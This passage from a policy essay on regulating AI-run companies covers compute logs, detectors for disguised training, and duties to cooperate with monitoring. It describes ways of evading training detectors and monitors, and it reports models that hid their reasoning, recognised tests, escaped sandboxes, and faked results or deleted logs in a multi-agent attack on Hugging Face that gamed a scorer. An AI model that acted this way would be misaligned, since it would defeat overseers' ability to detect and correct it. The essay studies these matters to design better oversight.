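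The missing hours could still matter a great deal. Legislators chose the threshold to identify companies that train very large models from scratch, but improving an existing model takes far less compute. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of a word). The AI could use the 36,000 chip-hours to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 120 billion tokens, which is ample for a specialised upgrade.

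To find the gap, a regulator has to know that the total was 720,000, which the provider's bill would show. But because a missing log carries its own penalty, an AI with something to hide would do better to fill the gap with a false entry, such as "answering customers' requests". The regulator would then need evidence of what the chips did.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers keep records for AI regulators, check what customers declare about their work, and cut off those who break the rules.

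To bill customers, providers already record who rented which machines and for how long, and customers can hardly alter those records. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep the data centre running, and some record how busy each chip is. A customer could change these patterns to mislead the provider, but this would probably slow down the customer's work. Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

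A provider can calculate a ceiling on a customer's compute from the bill alone, by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the hours rented. Counters inside the chips give a more accurate figure. Heim and colleagues think that even the ceiling is useful, because few customers rent enough chips to train an advanced model and the provider can ignore everyone else. That filter would miss A-corps, because the AI in the example rented 1,000 chips, while Heim and colleagues had in mind customers who rent tens of thousands. A provider would therefore have to keep detailed records for any customer that the registry lists as an A-corp, however small its order.

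Heim and colleagues suggest that large customers declare in advance what they will run. Software would check the declaration, and the provider's staff would follow up on doubtful cases. An A-corp's log could serve as the declaration.

This depends on the provider being independent of the developer. Google trains models in its own data centres, and other developers have close financial ties to the companies that supply their chips. Heim and colleagues warn that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. An AI that bought its own chips would have no provider, so a regulator would need another source of data, such as an electricity meter.

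The United States began building such a scheme in 2023, when an executive order called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Telling training from other work

An outsider can often tell training from inference, which is running a finished model. Inference involves passing data forward through the model. Training also requires a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update to the weights. Chips that train a large model together also tend to run at a steady high load and exchange data in regular patterns, with little internet traffic.

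Earlier classifiers of AI workloads had reached 95 percent accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubted that they would do as well in a working data centre. The classifiers' developers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware. An error rate of 5 percent might also be far too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Research published in 2026 tests harder cases, in which the operator tries to disguise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power draw and memory in use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) tests a power supply probe, which does not rely on the chip's software, on a single chip.

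*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe for a task closer to checking a log. The verifier first records the current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, and later flags anything that looks different. It needs no examples of forbidden work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for a whole data centre.

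| | Main result | Against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and Tajdari**: the chip's own readings | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly |
| **Gargiulo**: power draw of one chip | 97% of work classified correctly | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra test |
| **Kimpson**: current compared with declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training flagged | Same result for all five disguises tried |
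| **Kimpson and colleagues**: simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% of training runs detected, at a 1% false-alarm rate | As few as 27% of five-minute observations flagged, but at least 87% of runs detected over a day |

Rahman and Tajdari ran their test as a five-round contest in which an evader devised new tricks and a defender retrained the classifier on them. In the last round, the evader could study the previous classifier's internal workings. That classifier judged activity in five-second windows, so the evader could place four seconds of training across the boundary between two windows and fill less than half of each. Such tricks evaded the old classifier up to 94 percent of the time. Once the defender had retrained the classifier on examples of a trick, it always detected that trick. The figures of 43 to 87 percent are for tricks of this kind that the classifier had not yet been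 trained on.

The classifier did much better when training was spread over several chips, which have to exchange data with one another, and caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training. This is encouraging because an A-corp that wanted a substantial upgrade would probably need many chips.

#### False alarms and corrupted baselines

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, and a regulator could reduce the number by investigating only when many chips trigger alarms at the same time. Still, a detector that seems excellent in a laboratory can produce too many false alarms to be usable across a data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mislabelled about 3 percent of non-training work as training. If the same rate held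 for whole jobs, a provider that handled 10,000 non-training jobs a month would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the declared work, the monitor will treat training as normal, and the verifier may not notice. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training that ran alongside inference in one of the disguised runs, and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the verifier. It still caught undisguised training, so it would have seemed to work in a routine test. A regulator that used this method would have to supervise the first recordings closely.

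Kimpson tested one chip running a small model, and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector. An AI with much to gain would probably try this.

Disguising training can take much more compute, however. The most effective way to evade the simulated data-centre meter was to vary the amount of work drastically from one training step to the next. In small-scale tests, Kimpson and colleagues found that this took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. If those figures held in the example, an AI would need between about 69,000 and 132,000 chip-hours to get the benefit of 36,000 chip-hours of training, and would have to explain up to 18 percent of its rental instead of 5 percent.

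#### Readings that the AI cannot forge

A chip's own readings are reliable only if the AI can't change them. An AI that rents chips usually controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the machine, but an AI that owns its chips could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three protections, which they did not build: the monitoring program must read the counters from a source that the operator can't tamper with, the hardware must sign the readings, and the machine must prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program.

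Many recent processors, including the H100, already contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents the owner of the machine cannot read or alter. It can produce an attestation of which program it is running. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could one day use this to prove that they ran a particular safety test, or that they did not train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. When they wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in working data centres.

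An external probe avoids the problem of forged readings, but someone has to install it and keep the operator away from it.

### Why purpose is harder to verify than quantity

Even a perfect classifier would show only that the chips were used to train a model. Suppose a customer pays an A-corp to train a model on records of past negotiations. The A-corp could run the same training on a copy of its own model to become a better negotiator. The two runs could involve the same operations in the same order, so no meter could distinguish them. The second run is a breach because the A-corp uses the resulting weights itself. The log should therefore include a hash of the weights each run produces, so that a regulator can look for those weights in the A-corp's later work.

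An AI could also use inference for forbidden ends, such as writing training data for its successor, searching for better training methods or testing thousands of versions of its own instructions. A log entry that described this work as inference would be true but misleading. Much training now also consists of inference, because the model attempts a task many times and the training program then reinforces the successful attempts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable boundary for regulation, partly because models can now do more by computing for longer during use. It finds no comprehensive framework for governing this use of compute.

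The AI could also split, say, 36,000 chip-hours of training into 36 jobs, rent the chips from a dozen providers and label each job "testing". Each provider would see only a few small jobs. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which criminals break up a large payment to keep each part below the amount that banks must report. They suggest that providers share information in ways that protect customers' privacy.

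An A-corp's own log would cover every provider it used, which would make work split among providers easier to find if the hashes were accurate. Each job in a divided training run has to start from the weights the previous job produced, so the hashes would link the 36 jobs into one run.

Lawmakers could also write the primary duties so that they depend less on purpose. If the rule were that the A-corp may not train its own model "in order to become more capable", a court would have to determine why it ran the job. If a human instead had to approve any change to the weights the A-corp runs on, the court would only have to check the hashes and the approval. That rule would also catch harmless changes, and it would not cover improvements made through inference alone.

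### What to count

Two honest A-corps could do the same work and report different compute totals. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) examines this problem for developers, whose legal duties may depend on how much compute a model took. In the paper's example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the direct cost of its V3 model at less than $6 million. According to the paper, that figure left out the cost of training R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to teach V3.

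They would have developers count all the compute they use on a project, including compute for failed runs, discarded versions and preparing data. They see a loophole in an earlier recommendation by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to leave out discarded versions. They would exempt the compute used to make models and datasets that other people have released for free. But a developer could abuse this exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then completing it, so regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months.

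Casper and colleagues would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, so that thresholds do not discourage it. A threshold applies to a single total, so someone has to decide beforehand what counts towards it. An A-corp's log doesn't need the exemption, because it can list every task and the regulator can add up the entries that matter for a given rule. If safety work were exempt from the log, an AI could also keep self-improvement out of it by labelling it as safety work.

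The unit of measurement also matters. If the A-corp multiplied its 36,000 unexplained chip-hours by the chips' peak speed rather than their effective speed, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 5 × 10^22. An H100 can also perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so changing the format could double the FLOP with the same chips and hours. The log should therefore record the type of chip, the hours and the number format, so that the regulator can calculate the FLOP.

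An A-corp can also use compute without renting chips, by paying to send questions to another company's model. Casper and colleagues would count this compute and accept reasonable estimates of it based on the purchase price. They would require developers to explain each estimate and exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check, and an A-corp's log could follow the same rule.

### Existing duties to keep records

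The nearest existing duties fall on companies, and none of them requires a full account of what compute was for.

The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically throughout their lifetimes, though these rules do not yet apply. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and the companies that make or use the system must normally keep them for at least six months. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Logs from these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. An investigator could use these logs to learn how a system treated a particular person, but not whether the company had also used its chips to train something else.

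The Consolidated Audit Trail, an American database of share and options trading, is closer in form to a compute log. In May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9 percent and largely recovered within the hour. Regulators took months to explain the fall because trading records were scattered among exchanges and brokers. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body to build a single database that tracks every order from the customer's instruction to its execution or cancellation. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020. When one broker passes an order to another, both report it, and the database matches the two reports. An A-corp and its cloud provider could both report each block of compute in the same way.

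In 2016 the SEC expected the database to cost at most about $55 million a year to run, but the budget for 2025 was close to $250 million, partly because the database takes in hundreds of billions of records a day. Brokers sued over a plan that let the exchanges pass the whole cost on to them. A federal appeals court struck the plan down in July 2025, partly because the SEC had relied on its old cost estimates.

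Investors also sued, arguing in a Texas case filed in 2024 that the government may not collect records of everyone's trades without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

The third precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which extended US export controls on chips to remote use in November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS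 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so the 1,000 chips in the example would exceed it.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Counting them together makes it harder to stay under the limit by dividing customers among several sites. The rule also covers a data centre that changes its use of the chips after delivery.

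Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, to show that the suppliers did not know of a forbidden use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A compute-log law could similarly presume that any block of compute without a proper entry was used for unauthorised training.

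These records mostly cover who has access to the chips and how much capacity they have. Purpose matters only for one exemption, which covers computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the systems that choose which products or posts people see online. A company that relies on the exemption must file a notice with the Bureau. Checking the notice would be difficult for the reasons given above. Recommender systems also need training, so evidence that the chips were training a model would not show the notice was false.

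### Cost and customer privacy

An A-corp's log would be small compared with the stock market's. If the AI in the example logged each chip separately every 15 minutes, it would write about 2.9 million entries in 30 days. At 500 bytes each, they would take up about 1.4 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store.

Checking the log would cost more. Rahman and Tajdari's readings do not measurably slow the chips, but another monitoring method they cite, based on a software debugging tool, makes work take between 13 and 54 times as long. Investigating alarms takes people's time whichever method a regulator uses. The dispute over the audit trail suggests that lawmakers should decide who pays before anyone builds the system. Charging A-corps in proportion to the compute they use would be simple and would place most of the cost on those most able to train a powerful model.

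The log would also contain sensitive information about customers, even if codes replaced their names. Heim and colleagues would limit what providers collect to general facts about the work, and in many cases would let providers hold the records until a regulator has legal grounds to request them. A-corps could likewise keep their own logs and send the registry only the hourly hashes and monthly totals for each purpose. There would then be no central database of logs to steal, but a regulator would find it harder to spot patterns across many A-corps.

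Power and temperature readings reveal less than code or data would, but a detailed record of a chip's activity could still expose something about the design of the model it runs.

### Compute in other countries

An A-corp could avoid these requirements by renting chips in a country that requires no logs. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, customers may move elsewhere, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so. A foreign provider may also be unable to hand over records without breaking its own country's privacy law. The EU's highest court, for example, has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

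A country that registers an A-corp could require it to log all the compute it uses, including any it rents abroad, as tax authorities require residents to declare foreign income. But the A-corp would be the only source for the foreign part of the log unless the foreign provider agreed to confirm it.

The November 2026 rule relies on control of the chips instead. American export law continues to apply to American chips after they leave the country, which gives the government leverage over data centres abroad. The government could allow chip sales only if the buyer keeps compute logs and confirms its customers' entries. It already asks for something similar in some cases. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes export conditions that include a list of any cloud customers in certain countries who will use the chips remotely.

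It is uncertain how far this power extends. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau said that export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes. A court might therefore find that the Bureau has exceeded its authority.

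Heim and colleagues would prefer an international arrangement in which countries get access to advanced chips only if they oversee how people use them. They accept that this would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making such chips. Some governments may collect similar records for their own reasons. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A regulator could use those figures to spot a large data centre that had declared no chips, but would need customer records to find out that an A-corp had rented 1,000 chips.

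## Cooperating with monitoring

A compute log can show when an A-corp trained a model, but it reveals little about what the A-corp's AIs were trying to achieve. Monitoring can reveal more because it covers what the AIs do, and often what they write to themselves, while they work. Salib and Goldstein would require an AI to "affirmatively cooperate" with monitoring.

A speed camera needs no help from the driver. A tax inspector does need the taxpayer's help, because the taxpayer knows which accounts exist and where the receipts are. Monitoring an AI agent is closer to a tax inspection, since the agent starts its own sub-agents, chooses its tools and partly decides how much of its reasoning to write down. A duty to cooperate could ask four things of it:

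- not obstructing, which means leaving the monitoring software alone and not falsifying what it records;
- preserving evidence, such as messages and files that the agent would normally delete;
- answering truthfully when a monitor asks what it did and why;
- volunteering relevant facts that the monitor would otherwise miss.

Volunteering information is the most useful of these forms of cooperation and the hardest to write into law. To volunteer what a monitor would miss, an AI must know the monitor's blind spots, and that knowledge would also help it evade the monitor. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by listing facts that an AI must report whether or not the monitor has already seen them. The list might include any unauthorised channel between agents and any attempt by another AI to alter a log.

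### What counts as obstruction

American law already makes firms cooperate with inspectors, though it defines obstruction differently from one industry to the next.

| | What inspectors can ask for | What counts as obstruction | What the firm must report unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banks** | All the bank's affairs; examiners can question officers under oath | Corruptly obstructing an examination, punishable by up to five years in prison | Suspicious transactions |
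| **Workplaces** | Entry at reasonable times and private interviews with workers | Lying to inspectors or giving unauthorised warning of a visit; an employer who refuses entry usually just makes the inspector get a warrant | Deaths within 8 hours, and serious injuries such as amputations within 24 |
| **Drug factories** | Records, equipment and processes, but not most financial or research data | Refusing, delaying or limiting an inspection | Certain quality problems in approved drugs, within three working days |
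| **Firms under a corporate monitor** | Whatever the court order or settlement allows | Breaking the order or settlement | Often, evidence of further offences |

The bank rule would be awkward to apply to an AI because prosecutors have to prove a corrupt purpose. The drug rule avoids that problem. Since 2012, a drug has counted as adulterated if the factory's owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection, even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, and selling an adulterated drug is an offence. A similar rule could forbid an A-corp from selling any work it did while its monitoring was off. The regulator would not have to prove why the monitoring stopped, although the law would need an exception for accidental failures such as a network fault.

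The powers of corporate monitors show how extensive a duty to volunteer information can be. Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, settled American bribery charges in 2019 and promised to disclose evidence of other wrongdoing. Prosecutors later concluded that the company had withheld some. In 2023 it pleaded guilty and paid more than $206 million on top of the original settlement. The prosecutors could insist on candour because they had only suspended the first charges. A regulator could have similar leverage over an A-corp if the A-corp's registration depended on cooperation.

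Monitors also need limits. In 2013, a court found that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices and appointed a lawyer to monitor the company's antitrust compliance. Apple objected to his fees and to his requests to interview senior executives. An appeals court let him continue, on the understanding that he could demand only documents relevant to his assigned task. Monitors of AIs would need a similar limit because, as Salib accepts, an AI has reason to resist monitoring that its owner uses to control everything it does.

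### What there is to monitor

Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body that tests leading models before release. The monitor reads a record of the other AI's actions and sometimes its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It could also read messages between agents, or look at activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it runs.

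| | What it reveals | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Which commands the AI ran, what it bought and which files it opened | A harmful step can look routine, and the record may be false |
| **Written reasoning** | Plans and motives, often before the AI acts | The model may leave things out or give a misleading account |
| **Messages between agents** | Who proposed a plan and who joined it | Agents may use channels that nobody is watching |
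| **Activations** | Signs of a state that the model does not put into words | The monitor needs access to the running model, and detectors can miss behaviour unlike their training examples |

Researchers usually monitor activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, on examples of the behaviour they want to detect. Probes are attractive because the AI has less direct control over its activations than over its words. If an A-corp rents a commercial model, the developer would have to provide access to the activations, as with copies of the weights.

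Written reasoning is easier to use because anyone can read it. It is good evidence only if the model needs to write its reasoning down and can't easily control what it writes. Both became less true during 2026.

AISI tested whether models need to write their reasoning down by giving them mathematics problems and not letting them show any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model that can do this could presumably also plan a simple breach without writing anything down.

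The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a March 2026 study that gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in it. Most models complied less than 10 percent of the time. OpenAI found the result encouraging, but a later model, GPT-6 Astra, followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Models still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests tell the model what to leave out, they measure its ability to control its reasoning, not how often it would do so unprompted.

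OpenAI also told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, and Astra then sometimes wrote much less of it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. But Astra behaved better than its predecessor in other tests, with about half as many serious warning flags in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A model can therefore become safer on average while its remaining misconduct becomes harder to find.

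Reasoning can even mislead the monitor. In a simulated security test, AISI used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to check records in which GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, had broken the rules. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reported that the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records the test covered or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. It may have accepted plausible excuses, or shared blind spots with a model from the same family. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A regulator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either run flags a violation. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most 19 percent of the violations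 but produced more false alarms.

Monitors that see only actions have also become less reliable. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the sandbox with the weakest defences without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so less than 15 percent of the time. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs across all sandboxes. If it refused equally often in this one, it would have escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

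In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight* that oversight was likely to erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties oversight depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse by themselves.

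### Models that suspect a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and models often suspect they are in one. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Exame reported that, depending on the model, this happened in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real coding sessions OpenAI examined. Models seem fairly good at telling tests from real use, and the true rates of suspicion may be higher because a model may suspect a test without writing so.

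A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change its behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained two models to follow written rules against covert action, such as lying or secretly underperforming. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. So at least part of the improvement may have come from the models noticing the test.

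Monitoring would effectively deter an AI that always believed it might be watched, but an AI that could tell when nobody was watching might misbehave at those times. Workplace safety law addresses a similar problem by making it a crime to give an employer unauthorised advance notice of an inspection. A regulator could sample an AI's ordinary work instead of using special tests, so the AI would have no artificial situation to recognise. The AI might still learn which kinds of work are rarely sampled, so the regulator would have to vary the selection at random.

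### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The incident gives some idea of how much cooperation would have helped. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the main week. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

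OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but by July 4 some were leaving messages in an internal store of software packages, and their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and on July 6 replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests the next day. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in the new store, and others soon found them. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

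OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack late. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An internal alert flagged unusual account activity on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

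#### What the investigators could reconstruct

OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. This let them work out who had assigned tasks to whom, when most agents joined the attack and what reasons the agents gave. The investigators also traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

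Most transcripts lacked small parts, and none gave the time of individual actions, which the investigators had to estimate. Some agents had also communicated elsewhere. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results, in which the agent had run something other than the recorded command. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. By July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until July 20. The investigators thought agents were unlikely to have materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

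OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is more reassuring. It states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the graders and monitors read different logs from the ones the investigators received.

There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The model had also run about 5 percent of the agents involved. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

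OpenAI chose the period and agreed on the seven questions that the investigators could answer, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that they noted anything OpenAI withheld that was important to their conclusions, and that it twice invited them back to see more data. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, some readers objected that the company under investigation had set the terms. One suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR itself has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the worst ones to independent researchers.

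The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by stationing government evaluators inside AI companies, much as American bank regulators keep examiners at the largest banks. Evaluators already on site could have asked OpenAI on July 5 to copy the messages before it replaced the store. The draft would place this duty on developers, so it would not oblige the AIs to help. Resident evaluators could come to depend on the company's staff for explanations, and they would have the same large volume of transcripts to review.

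#### What a duty to cooperate would have changed

A ban on obstruction would have covered the faked results, even though the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. The law should not require intent to deceive a human, because false entries mislead human investigators whatever the AI intended.

A duty to preserve evidence would have mattered most for OpenAI, which itself erased the earlier message board. Replacing a compromised system is sensible, but OpenAI could have copied the old one first. Some agents also tried to delete their own logs.

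A duty to answer truthfully would have achieved little here. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so the investigators could not question it. Even a restarted model would have had no information about July beyond what someone gave it, because the instances that took part had ended. Answers from those instances might not have helped much either. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported on a separate AISI study of five models, all of which cheated in some cybersecurity tests. When asked, the models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

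A single unprompted report on July 11, when the attack took off, could have changed the outcome by alerting OpenAI nine days before it found the culprits. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one declined to take part in it because it was malicious. But when the investigators searched the transcripts, they found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to do it, and one remarked that there was no user to notify.

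A duty to report would work better in groups that include different models, because their decisions would be more independent. If each of the 700 attackers had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^700, or about 99.9 percent. But the agents were mostly copies of one model, and over 90 percent of those already established on the board joined the attack, so their decisions were far from independent.

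The agents would also have needed somewhere to send a report, which only OpenAI could have provided. No fine could have deterred them, since they owned nothing and would stop running within days. A duty to cooperate can affect agents like these only through how developers train and instruct them.

### Training AIs to cooperate

Developers already say they want cooperative models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company trains for. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, to be open about its reasoning, and to report dangerous misconduct by itself or other AIs without being asked. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026, is more general. It makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation, lists honesty and transparency among its five central values,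 and subjects the model's work to human oversight.

Models do not always meet the aims set out in these documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was a publicly released model, yet some of its instances joined the July attack. Instructions seem to help. OpenAI later found that models' tendency to break into outside infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. However, this finding also comes from a test, which the models may have recognised.

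The two documents also leave open whom an AI should cooperate with. Claude's constitution refers to reporting to Claude's "principals", meaning Anthropic and the businesses and people who use Claude, but not government regulators. If an A-corp's owner told an AI trained this way to keep quiet, it might obey. A legal duty to cooperate would have to take priority over such an instruction, and developers would have to train AIs accordingly.

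An AI willing to answer any regulator might also answer an impostor. The registry could give official monitors their own keys, so that an AI could check a monitor's signature before disclosing anything.

### Whether penalties teach concealment

Suppose a monitor reads an AI's reasoning, finds a plan to break a rule and reports it, and the AI is fined. The AI could learn from this to stop planning breaches or to stop writing its plans down.

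Training can produce the second result. In an experiment OpenAI published in 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but often no longer mentioned it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion said the likely cause was that training rewarded finished tasks and penalised visible cheating, so hidden cheating received the most reward. The commenter thought that a separate training phase that rewarded only clear reasoning would avoid this conflict.

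The July agents fit the pattern. They believed that the scorer would check their actions, and many looked for ways to falsify the record of those actions. Yet they discussed these plans openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest, though they are not sure, that the models may never have learned to conceal their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The agents may instead have assumed that the scorer would not look there.

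Unlike a training penalty, a legal fine need not change a model's weights. But an AI that can plan ahead could still learn to hide its written reasoning if it works out that the reasoning could cost it money. The law could reduce this incentive by penalising breaches but not what the AI writes in its reasoning, so an AI that wrote openly about a plan and then dropped it would owe nothing. Hiding the reasoning would carry a separate penalty, as a missing log would.

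In the United States, pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. An AI could likewise earn leniency by promptly reporting an accidental breach.

Retraining could undo this protection, so lawmakers could forbid developers from using an AI's disclosures to a monitor as a training signal. This would make misconduct harder to correct, because disclosures about it are some of the best material for doing so. Developers could still fix the conditions that led to the breach, such as the impossible tasks in the July test.

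### What monitoring reveals about users

Monitoring can expose more of users' private information than an AI's reports to regulators do. For example, an assistant helping a patient choose a treatment will write about the diagnosis in its reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning reveals the diagnosis.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 30 experts, points out that investigators need records of what a system did to trace an error, but that the same records can become a form of surveillance. Its examples include a medical agent whose audit trail contains intimate information and a home security agent whose data someone might later use for another purpose. The report recommends layered audit trails, role-based access, and disclosure of only the parts that answer a legitimate question.

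An A-corp could apply this by keeping the full record encrypted and letting monitoring software read it on the A-corp's own machines. The software would send the regulator an alert with the relevant passage, and a person would have to state a reason to read more of the record. The law could also bar officials from using what they found against the user, except perhaps where someone's life was in danger. Otherwise monitoring would let officials search people's private affairs without the usual safeguards.

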